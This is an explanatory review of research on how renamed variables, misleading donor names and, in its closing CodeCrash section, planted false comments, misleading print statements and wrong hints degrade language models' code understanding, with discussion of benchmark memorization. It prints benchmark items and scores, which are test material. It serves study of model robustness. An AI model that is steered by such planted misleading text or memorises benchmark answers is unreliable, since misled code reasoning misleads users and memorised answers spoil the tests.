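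The evidence that renaming lowers accuracy is stronger than the evidence that one kind of renaming lowers it more than another. In all eight pairings of model and benchmark, the average score after renaming was below the original. There is also fairly good evidence that look-alike names lower accuracy most, at least on LiveCodeBench, where every model did worst with them. The order of the other three kinds changes from row to row and may be mostly noise.

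### Old answers to new questions

Le and colleagues offer an explanation for the drops. They suspect that models had memorized some of the answers and that familiar names acted as keys for retrieving them. To check, they had GPT-4o write new inputs and counted how often models still gave the old output. These are the counts for three of the models:

| Model | Benchmark | Original names | Look-alike | Misleading |
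|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ClassEval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ClassEval | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | LiveCodeBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | ClassEval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LiveCodeBench | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Le and colleagues go too far in calling the probability of accidental matches negligible. Suppose the published input for `add_up` was [2, 5, 3] and the new one is [2, 5, 4]. A model whose sum is one too low will answer 10, the old output, without having memorized it. Excluding programs with very few possible outputs doesn't remove this risk for programs that return small whole numbers.

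The comparison between names is more convincing than the raw counts. Look-alike names led GPT-4o to make more errors on the published inputs, so if the old outputs were accidental, they should have become more common with look-alikes, but they became rarer. Recall is also plausible for these programs in particular. *LiveCodeBench* reports that GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended, which suggests that it had seen some of the earlier ones.

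Still, so few cases can't support much. If names made no difference, each of the 15 old answers that GPT-4o gave under original or misleading names would be equally likely to appear under either. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would then occur less than 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o's 13 and 5 and about 42% for Llama's 9 and 5. These estimates make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat the cases as independent. The benchmark contains up to six solutions to the same problem, so a model that remembers one problem's answer can produce several matches. In principle, GPT-4o's 13 could come from as few as three problems.

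The counts also explain the accuracy drops poorly. With misleading names, GPT-4o almost stopped giving old outputs, yet it lost only about one correct answer in 147 on the published inputs. With look-alikes, it gave more old outputs than with misleading names but lost about 21 correct answers. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench but still lost 7.5 points on it with look-alikes. If memorized answers had been the main source of the models' accuracy, the drops should have been largest where recall disappeared.

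The test may underestimate memorization. A new input already makes the prompt differ from anything the model has seen, so a model might recall the answer only for the published input. Comparing accuracy on the original and renamed programs with the new inputs would have been a stronger test, but Le and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their results make it likely that names sometimes trigger a memorized answer in GPT-4o, but give little reason to think that this accounts for most of the harm from renaming.

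### The renamed classes as a benchmark

Le and colleagues released the renamed ClassEval programs as ClassEval-Obf ("Obf" is short for "obfuscated"). It contains all four kinds of renaming and is meant to measure more fairly whether a model can follow code, since the names give less help. They argue that it reduces inflated gaps between models.

Renaming changes the comparison between models only modestly for output prediction. Averaged over the four renamings, Qwen3-Coder scores about 86%, DeepSeek V3 83%, Llama 79% and GPT-4o 73%. The models rank in the same order as on the original classes, and the gap between first and last shrinks from 16 points to about 14. The average doesn't show DeepSeek's 21-point loss with look-alikes, which is probably the benchmark's most useful finding about that model. For summaries, renaming widens the gaps between models whose scores on the original classes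 were almost identical.

If a public set of renamed programs ends up in training data, a model may recognize `adrenaline_fd` as readily as the original name. Generating new names for every evaluation would avoid this. Le and colleagues also recommend combining renaming with new inputs, because a model can otherwise recognize a program by its structure and recall the published answer.

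## CruxEval with renamed variables: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and smaller models

Le and colleagues advised combining renaming with new inputs. Spiess and colleagues made each change separately to CruxEval, the standard academic benchmark for output prediction. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest of late 2025.

### The 800 functions

To build the benchmark, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, had a language model write the programs. They gave Meta's Code Llama 34B the name of one of 69 built-in Python methods for strings, lists and dictionaries, and it wrote a function using that method and five test inputs. Running the code supplied the correct outputs. From about 102,000 functions, the researchers removed those that used imports, randomness or difficult arithmetic, aiming to keep only what a good programmer could work out mentally in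 about a minute. They then drew 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long and with one input. This is a slightly condensed version of one of them:

```python
def f(nums):
    for i in range(1 - len(nums), 0):
        nums.append(nums[i])
    return nums
```

For [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], the function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. Negative positions count from the end of the list, and the end moves each time the loop adds an element. GPT-4 did not account for this and repeated the last four numbers of the original list. Overall, it scored 63% when answering directly and 82% when working step by step.

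Every function has the name `f`, so only the names inside it can help or mislead. In one case they may have misled GPT-4:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

Called this way, the method trims its first argument, so the function removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the reverse of what the names suggest. For the inputs 'hymi' and 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf', there is nothing to remove, so the function returns 'hymi'. Even with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', which is what remains after removing the first string from the second. Gu and colleagues suspect that the name `prefix` misled it. The unusual way of calling the method could also have caused the error.

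### Common names in the wrong place

Spiess and colleagues collected identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and used them to replace the identifiers in each CruxEval program. They drew the new names at random but favored the most common ones. The first function above might become this (the names are invented for illustration):

```python
def f(name):
    for key in range(1 - len(name), 0):
        name.append(name[key])
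    return name
```

These names are familiar to any model trained on Python, so they don't look strange the way `var1` or `IllIIl` do. They can still mislead unintentionally. For example, `name` suggests a string, but here it holds a list of numbers. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the original name's correct cue or from gaining a false one.

These are the results for eight of the models:

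| Model | Original names (%) | Random common names (%) | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 | −23.5 | −24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 | −0.9 | −1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 | −3.3 | −3% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63 | 66.13 | −2.5 | −4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.13 | 61.25 | −4.9 | −7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 48.88 | 47.00 | −1.9 | −4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88 | 34.63 | −3.3 | −9% |
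| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.50 | 16.00 | −6.5 | −29% |

All 14 models lost accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues checked each loss with McNemar's test, which uses only the programs a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. Six of the 14 losses were statistically significant, but Gemini 3 Pro's was not.

The DeepSeek-R1 8B model is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. This training raised its score on the original programs by 28 points but made it little more resistant to renaming. When variables were renamed, it lost more points than plain Llama but a slightly smaller share of its correct answers.

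A response with several completed assertions counted as correct if any of them was right, which favored models that wrote more. This affects the original and renamed programs alike, so it matters more for comparing models than for measuring how much renaming lowers accuracy.

### Other changes that cost GPT-5.2 as much

On this evidence alone, GPT-5.2 would seem to depend on names far more than the other models do. But its score also collapsed when the names stayed the same. Spiess and colleagues rewrote the code in other behavior-preserving ways, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops and inserting lines that never run. In separate experiments they altered the inputs, or reworded the prompt to tell the model to track types and possible errors. These are the percentages of correct answers:

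| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Names | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Structure of the code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Prompt and inputs | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

The last three rows cover the 684 programs with ten altered inputs each. On those programs the unchanged scores were within half a point of the first row.

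GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the exact published combination of program, input and prompt, and between 75% and 80% whenever the researchers changed something. When only the prompt changed, the model still saw the original programs, names and inputs but lost 23 points, so reliance on names can't explain that drop.

The last row also suggests that the altered inputs were not noticeably harder to trace. With the reworded prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the published inputs and 76.0% on the altered ones.

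It is fairer to compare GPT-5.2's 75.8% on renamed programs with its 79.6% on altered inputs, where the names were intact but the published answers no longer applied, than with the 99%. The drop from renaming is then about 4 points, close to GPT-5 Nano's 3.3. This estimate is rough because the two scores come from different inputs and slightly different sets of programs, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 is about as sensitive to names as most of the other models.

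### Direct answers by default

Spiess and colleagues left the three commercial models on their default settings because developers often do the same. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", meaning that it does not reason before it answers. The guide recommends compensating for this by encouraging the model to outline its steps, but the CruxEval prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT output any extra information". GPT-5.2 therefore had no chance to trace a program step by step, either before answering or in its answer.

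A score of 75–80% is believable for a model answering without reasoning first, given GPT-4's 63% in 2024. The researchers were puzzled that GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on altered inputs. They suggest that Nano may be a compressed copy of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that Nano was reasoning and GPT-5.2 was not. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* notes that the available effort settings differ between models, and the GPT-5.2 guide lists several options that work only with reasoning off and don't work with GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3 Pro also reasons by default. The comparison between the two strongest models is therefore largely between a direct answer and a reasoned one, and it can't show how GPT-5.2 would handle renamed programs with reasoning on.

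The wording of the prompt also had a strong effect. In a further test with inputs that make the programs crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time with the standard prompt, which never mentions errors, and 81% of the time with the reworded one. But with the reworded prompt, it also wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. These false predictions could account for the 3.6 points it lost on the altered inputs, but for only a small part of the 23 it lost on the published ones.

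### Where the 99% could come from

The lack of reasoning explains why GPT-5.2 scored in the seventies, but it makes the 99% harder to explain, because the same model with the same settings should not have been able to trace nearly every program correctly. The most obvious explanation is that the model had memorized answers. CruxEval has been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives its knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025. Memorization would also explain why altering inputs and renaming variables lowered scores so much.

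Memorization explains the effect of the reworded prompt less well. The rewording left the function and the input exactly as published, so a model that had memorized the output for that pair should still have recalled it. To explain the effect, GPT-5.2 would have to have learned the items together with the standard prompt, for example from published logs of earlier evaluations. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that something differed in the first run, such as the reasoning setting. With reasoning on, a score near 99% would be unremarkable. Spiess and colleagues report default settings throughout, and repeating the original condition would be an easy way to check.

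They did not report how often GPT-5.2's wrong answers on altered inputs repeated the published output, which Le and colleagues checked on ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used another direct test to look for contamination in mathematics benchmarks. A model is given only the beginning of a problem, such as the first 60%, and continues from there. If it often reproduces the missing text or reaches the right answer without the whole question, the problem was probably in its training data. The same test could be run on CruxEval by giving a model the first half of each function and counting how often it completes the rest word for word.

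Gemini 3 Pro may have memorized the benchmark too. It's impossible to tell from its scores, because a model that can work out nearly every answer doesn't need to recall them. But renaming barely affects it on functions this short.

### Getting every input right

Average accuracy can hide a model that handles most inputs to a program and fails on the rest. Spiess and colleagues therefore added a strict measure, which credits a program only if the model predicts the output correctly for all of its inputs:

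strict score = programs with every output correct / all programs

Gemini 3 Pro scored 97%, GPT-5 Nano 83% and GPT-5.2 56%. The best open model, Nemotron 14B, scored 33%. The researchers argue that this is a better test of understanding, since anyone who understands a program should get it right for any input.

The measure is harsh, because one wrong answer in ten fails the whole program. A reader who understood every function but slipped at random on 1% of inputs would score about 90%. Most of GPT-5.2's fall from 99% on the published inputs to 56% on this measure comes from its lower accuracy on altered inputs and from having ten chances to err on each program instead of one. If its mistakes had fallen at random across programs, its average accuracy of 79.6% would have given a strict score of only about 10%. Its errors were instead clustered, as it handled more than half of the programs reliably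 and failed repeatedly on some of the others. This is what one would expect from a model that answers at a glance, since only some functions are simple enough for that.

The strict scores come from programs with their original names, so they don't support the claim that GPT-5.2 relies on names. If anything, they weaken it, because the model made at least one error on 44% of these programs.

### Renaming tests on later models

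No one seems to have published a test of how renaming affects output prediction in a frontier model newer than GPT-5.2. In a similar test, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether automatic edits had broken Java programs (*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*). The model's verdicts hardly changed when they added comments and unused code. But they renamed nothing, and they too ran the model at its default reasoning effort of "none".

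The two closest renaming studies used different tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested models that fix real bugs in large projects, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public code. They renamed files, functions and classes consistently, so that `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite` wherever it appeared, and left outside libraries alone. These are the shares of bugs the models fixed, and the extra steps they took:

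| Model | Original names (%) | New names (%) | Extra actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 112% |

Renaming did more harm than rewording the bug report, reordering the code or rewriting the code near the bug. In a separate check, the researchers revealed each bug report piece by piece, without the code, and human judges looked for details in the model's output that it had not yet been given. They found clear signs of memorization in more than 65% of the problems for every model.

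Chen and colleagues then applied all four changes to 110 problems that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the changes, whereas the same changes had lowered its score on the older problems by 11 points. They conclude that the loss comes from familiarity with the old projects. The evidence is limited, because 17.3% is only 19 problems. A loss in the same proportion as before would have been four or five problems, which random variation could have hidden.

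*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave so that software can check the design for errors. The model worked from English descriptions, with either the original identifiers or random strings in their place. On the 90 tasks that the researchers could grade in two ways, the random strings lowered accuracy from 31.8% to 21.3% under the benchmark's usual grading. Much of this drop occurred because the usual grading looks for exact names, and many descriptions never mention all of them. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not its random replacement, `Octvcq`. When the researchers graded what the specifications do, regardless of their names, the scores were 38.4% with the original identifiers and 35.3% with random strings, a difference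 that could be due to chance.

They also trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different half of the tasks, so that they knew which tasks each copy had seen. Renaming still lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on the tasks it had not seen, so a drop after renaming does not prove that a model had memorized the tasks. Renaming also does not fully erase what a model has memorized. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to the correct specifications, and about half of that gain remained after renaming.

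## Face/Off: programs given the names of another program

A model may become less accurate after renaming because it lost a helpful name or because a false one misled it. Neither Le and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues tested which had happened. Shen and colleagues designed their September 2026 study to find out. They replaced the names in each program with those of a second program, picked at random, and checked whether the model's answers moved toward a description of the second program. They call this method Face/Off. It tests for what they call "lexical superstition", in which a model gives names too much weight even though it can read the instructions.

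Most of the models tested came out in 2023 or 2024. The larger ones are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and the smaller ones include CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are older. None is a reasoning model, and the worked example in the summary prompt goes straight from the code to the answer. The scores therefore show how well models judge code without reasoning through it first, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

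### Borrowing a complete set of names

Shen and colleagues compared the original programs with three renamed versions. One version has similar names, which they selected with the help of CodeBERT, so that `add_up` might become `sum_up`. Another has neutral names such as `func0` and `var0`. The third has misleading names from a donor program. The donor's function name replaces the function name, its first parameter replaces the first parameter, and so on in order of appearance. If the donor were a program that loads settings from a file, the summing function might look like this (the names are invented for illustration):

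```python
def load_settings(path):
    settings = 0
    for line in path:
        settings = settings + line
    return settings
```

A donor program's names suggest a coherent but false account of the code that receives them, because one programmer chose them all for a single purpose. The donor also has a written description, so the researchers know what answer to expect from a model misled by the names.

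Where the data had categories, each donor program came from a different category than the program that received its names, but no one checked that the two differed in meaning. Some donors' names will have suited the receiving program fairly well by chance, which probably makes misleading names look less harmful than they are.

Most of the programs came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from public projects with their documentation. These functions often can't be run before and after renaming, as Le and colleagues did with their programs, because they depend on code elsewhere in the project. Shen and colleagues instead compared the parsed structure of the two versions. Where the renaming tool failed, they finished the renaming by hand, so that every version of the dataset contains the same 600 examples. If a description mentioned the function by name, they changed the name there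 too.

### Matching, search, summaries and completion

In the matching task, a model sees a function and a short description and decides whether they belong together. Half of the pairs are genuine. The others combine a function with a randomly chosen description, so a model that always answers no scores 50%. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
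|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |

Most of the lost points come from the models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with misleading ones, but still rejected nearly all the wrong descriptions. Llama 3 also accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions with misleading names, up from none with the original names.

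The paper gives two scores for GPT-3.5 with neutral names, 67.6% in the main results and 71.5% in two later comparisons. The second figure matches its score with similar names, so the researchers may have swapped the two columns in one place. Whichever figure is correct, GPT-3.5 scored lowest with misleading names, and it did so with zero, one and two examples in the prompt.

For code search, a model turns the query and each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the functions by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The scores are again mean reciprocal ranks, in percent:

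| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

In Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GraphCodeBERT was trained on scrambled code, and shuffled names did little more harm than random ones. Shen and colleagues trained the model on ordinary code, so misleading names appeared only in the test, where it scored 34 points lower with them than with neutral names. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that the 2023 models had learned to discount names during training.

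For summaries, each model described a function in one sentence. Shen and colleagues scored the sentence with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference description. All eight models scored lower after renaming, and lowest with misleading names. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 with the original names, 14.4 with neutral names and 13.7 with misleading ones. The smaller CodeT5 scored 22.6, 16.8 and 11.7. In *Understanding Code Semantics* (2023), Mondal, Lodha and colleagues had already found that CodeT5 and CodeBERT lost at least 4 points on a similar measure, BLEU, when the code had neutral names.

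The drops in the summary scores are hard to interpret. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) cites earlier research in which differences of less than two points on such measures did not reliably reflect human judgments of the summaries. For three of the four larger models, the gap between neutral and misleading names is smaller than that. Shen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 programs with all the symbols in random order, which destroys the program. Its summaries scored 15.0, the same as for intact programs with neutral names. Words such as `price`, `discount` and `total` are evidently enough to guess the topic even when jumbled, and a summary that gets the topic right scores higher. A single name can also greatly affect a summary. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), Chen, Chu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-Coder correctly described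 a function as computing a final price from a ratio. After they renamed the variable `price` to `efg`, the model described the function as retrieving a random parameter.

The completion task has a firmer standard of correctness. It uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The model receives a function's first line and the beginning of its body, without the problem description, and writes the rest. These are the percentages of completed functions that passed the tests:

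| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

The conditions rank differently here. All four models did better with neutral names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did better with neutral names than with the originals. Shen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a similar name can bring in associations that a placeholder does not. Most of the scores are consistent with a set of 127 programs, so DeepSeek's gain of about 3 points amounts to four programs and could easily be chance.

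Its loss of 32 points between neutral and misleading names is far too large for that. Still, the model has to guess what the function is supposed to do, and the name is part of the evidence, so a false name works much like a false instruction in this task. A programmer given the first lines of a function called `load_settings` would probably also try to load settings.

### Choosing between the true description and the donor's

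The matching scores can't settle whether models believed the misleading names. A model that rejects the correct description of a misnamed function may have been misled, or it may only have noticed that the names and the description disagree. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the question. They showed the model a function with two descriptions, its own and the donor's, and asked which one fitted. These are the percentages of correct choices:

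| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Neutral names did not lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. It still chose the right description 99% of the time, so the rest of the program was enough to go on. With the donor's names, it chose the donor's description for about one program in four. Losing a useful cue can't explain these errors, because neutral names remove the same cue.

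GPT-3.5 lost 11 points when the true names were removed and another 29 when the donor's names replaced them. Its final score of 52% is close to chance, which could mean that it was guessing or that it followed the instructions in about half of the programs and the names in the other half. The other three models still chose the true description about three times in four, so they usually followed the instructions rather than the names.

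Strange combinations of names and code might make a model more error-prone whatever alternative description it is offered. Offering the true description beside that of a third, unrelated program would test for this. Shen and colleagues don't report such a test for the choice between descriptions, but they made an equivalent comparison for the summaries. Summaries of programs with misleading names resembled the donor's description more than an unrelated one, though less than the correct one. The result was the same when they used the model's own earlier summaries as the references.

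Some of that resemblance could arise without any misunderstanding. A model might accurately write that the function above "adds each line in the path to the settings", and the sentence would share words with the donor's description because it repeats the names. The task of choosing between two descriptions avoids this problem, since the model doesn't write a description, and it is the best evidence in the study that models follow false names. The researchers also tried changing the prompts and training data, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

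### An average that became a count of odd and even numbers

One of the completion problems shows how a false name can take over. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, computes how far a list of numbers lies from its mean on average. For [1, 2, 3, 4] the mean is 2.5, the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the answer is 1.0. The first line of the body computes the mean, and the model has to supply the rest. With the donor's names, GPT-3.5 received this beginning:

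```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

GPT-3.5 added three lines. The first counts the even values in the list and stores the result in `even_count`, overwriting the mean computed on the line above. The second subtracts this count from the length of the list to get the number of odd values. The third returns the difference between the two counts, which is 0 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-3.5 had completed the function correctly with the original names and with neutral ones.

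It is unclear why GPT-3.5 succeeded with neutral names, because many calculations begin with a mean and `func0` doesn't indicate which one should follow. The paper's illustration shows an example call with the result 1.0, which would point to the right calculation, since the variance of the same numbers is 1.25. If the model saw this example, its count of even and odd numbers contradicted a stated result as well as the code. However, the paper's description of the method mentions only the function's first line and the start of its body. If the prompt contained nothing else, GPT-3.5 may have recalled the published solution. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen their benchmarks in training.

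The researchers also tried swapping two of the program's own names, so that the function became `mean` and the variable that holds the mean became `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5 simply returned the variable. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understood the variable through its new name. The function's new name explains the result equally well, since a function called `mean` should return the mean, which is what the variable holds.

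The researchers picked this single case from programs that the model got right before renaming and wrong afterwards, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

### Function names and outside names

To find out which names matter most, Shen and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen identifier in each program and compared the summaries. The average ROUGE-L score was 16.8 when they replaced the function's name, 18.5 for a parameter's and 19.0 for a local variable's. How often a name appears can't explain the difference, because a function's name appears only about once in its own code, while parameters appear about three times. A more likely reason is that a function's name often sums up the whole program, while a variable's name describes only one value. The three groups contain different programs, though, so the researchers treat the result as an association.

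Wang and colleagues also found that function names matter most for Java code search. But this can depend on the model. Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025), in *SACL*, had two search models look for the solutions to HumanEval problems. They removed the comments and docstrings from the correct solution and replaced some of its names with placeholders, leaving the other programs unchanged. With GIST-large, the correct solution fell to 20th place on average without its function name and to 5th without its variable names. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it ranked 2nd on average without its function name and 22nd without its variable names.

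The names of functions defined outside the snippet also matter. When Shen and colleagues gave these functions neutral names too, by adding lines such as `func1 = combine`, accuracy on the matching task was 2 to 4 points lower than with neutral local names and a similar amount of irrelevant added code. They needed the irrelevant code as a control because adding code can itself lower accuracy. With the original names, it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 14 points, more than neutral names did, while the other three models lost less than 1 point.

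### Variable types as a control

Names can be legitimate evidence in all four tasks, so Shen and colleagues added a test in which the nearby code determines the answer. The model had to choose the type of one variable from 15 labels, such as whole number, text or dictionary (a table that maps keys to values). For example, the line `cache = {}` makes `cache` a dictionary, and renaming it `is_valid`, which suggests a true-or-false value, would not change its type.

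They selected 317 variables from 217 Python projects, keeping only those whose type followed from the surrounding code, and removed annotations and comments that stated it. Then they changed the name of that one variable to a neutral name or to a real name that usually goes with a different type. These are the percentages of correct types:

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
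|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Neutral | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Accuracy differed from that with the original names by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones, the opposite of what would happen if the misleading names had confused the model.

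Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when local code is enough to answer the question. This is plausible and agrees with the modest losses that misleading names caused in output prediction, where the code also determines the answer. But the control also changes only one name in each program, whereas the main experiments replace every name the program defines. A smaller change would probably have a smaller effect on any task. Many of the questions were also so easy that the models answered nearly all of them correctly, which leaves little room for names to help or harm.

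### Fair and unfair uses of names

Descriptions often share words with a function's name, so replacing the names would lower search and summary scores even for a reader who understood the program perfectly. If so, the study partly measures the loss of information that the tasks were meant to reward models for using.

Shen and colleagues accept that using names can be a legitimate way to do better on such tasks. But they note that only 2 of the 600 descriptions contain the function's exact name, so changing the descriptions to match the new names can't have moved the averages much. They also cite the comparisons with the donor's description, which show answers moving in a particular direction. They say this evidence reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

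The figure of 2 in 600 addresses only a narrow version of the objection. A description can share the words "mean" and "deviation" with `mean_absolute_deviation` without containing the full name, and that overlap would still raise the score. The drops in search and summaries with neutral names therefore remain ambiguous. The objection applies much less to the choice between two descriptions, because three of the four models chose almost perfectly without informative local names.

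*CLARC* offers a fairer test of search. Its 1,245 evaluation examples are C and C++ functions from 45 public projects. Two language models wrote the search queries, with instructions to describe each function's purpose without using its identifiers. In a blind comparison on a sample of the functions, graders rated these queries at least as highly as descriptions by experienced engineers. The benchmark also separates functions by how much they depend on other code. These are the mean reciprocal ranks, in percent, before and after the change to neutral names:

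| Search model | Standard library only | Types defined elsewhere in the project | Helper functions, with their code included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 58.8 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 15.7 | 17.8 → 5.2 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 80.2 → 70.1 | 81.7 → 37.1 | 78.8 → 29.4 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 86.2 → 84.0 | 91.6 → 67.7 | 64.9 → 34.2 |
| OASIS | 86.5 → 83.7 | 88.3 → 68.9 | 63.5 → 36.1 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 86.9 → 84.2 | 92.1 → 77.2 | 85.4 → 58.6 |

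When placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b` replaced the original names, the three best models lost just 2 to 3 points on functions that need only the standard library, so they could find a function by what its code does. Random strings did more harm, and Nomic Embed Code fell to 72.8 on the same functions, perhaps because you can still tell from the placeholders which names are functions and which are variables.

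Much of the larger loss on functions with custom types may be unavoidable. One of these functions tests a value of type `OptAnc`, and without that name, a reader of the snippet can't know what the type represents. This explanation is less convincing for the last column, where the snippets include the helper functions' code. Even Voyage-code-3 lost 27 points on those snippets, so long programs with no informative names seem to be hard for these models even when the necessary code is present. CLARC has no misleading names, however, so it doesn't test whether search models follow them.

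In practice, a badly named function is also ranked against well-named ones. When Gupta and colleagues removed the docstrings and informative names from every program in the collection, text-embedding-3-small ranked the correct solution 26th on average, down from first. When they removed them only from the correct solution, it fell to 97th, behind irrelevant programs with good names and documentation.

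Shen and colleagues' search experiments probably overstate the problem for the best current search models, because text-embedding-3 is a weak choice for code. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 embedding models a solution to a programming problem and had them search for solutions to it in other programming languages. The large version of text-embedding-3 returned one in its top ten results for 50% of queries and the small version for 18%, compared with more than 98% for Voyage-code-3 and the larger Qwen3 models. The text-embedding-3 models were much better than those models at finding other programs by the same author, which suggests that their embeddings reflect style, including naming habits, more than function.

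Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026), in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, reach a similar conclusion about searches that use one piece of code to find others like it. They had a language model rewrite programs in a uniform style, then removed comments, replaced names with `v1`, `v2` and so on, or did both. They report that the strongest models were largely robust to such changes, while tidier code with added comments raised the precision of a weak model, Code Llama, by 28 or 29 points. But the precision of CodeXEmbed, a strong model, fell from 87% to 72% on Java programs when the rewritten code had no comments.

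## CodeCrash: false comments, misleading print statements and wrong hints

A comment can state the wrong behavior outright, while a misleading name can only suggest it. Lam and colleagues measured how much less accurately models predict a program's output when the program contains such false statements. Their benchmark, CodeCrash, has 1,279 questions, the 800 from CruxEval and 479 about 85 LiveCodeBench programs. They tested 17 non-reasoning models, mostly from 2024, and three reasoning models from early 2025. All are now well behind the strongest systems.

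### Three kinds of false text in one program

This is one of the LiveCodeBench programs, with different variable names and no type annotations:

```python
def minimumCost(text):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[k] != text[k - 1]:
            total += min(k, len(text) - k)
    return total
```

The loop compares each character with the one before it and adds a cost wherever the two differ. In the string '0011' this happens once, at position 2, where the cost is the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2, so the function returns 2.

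The researchers added false text in three ways, each in a separate version of the program. Here is how each one changes the end of the function:

```python
    # Version 1: false comment
    return total  # This function maps any input directly to zero as part of its design.

    # Version 2: misleading print statement
    print('Provides a static output of zero, not influenced by any parameters passed.')
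    return total

    # Version 3: wrong hint
    return total  # The return value is 3
```

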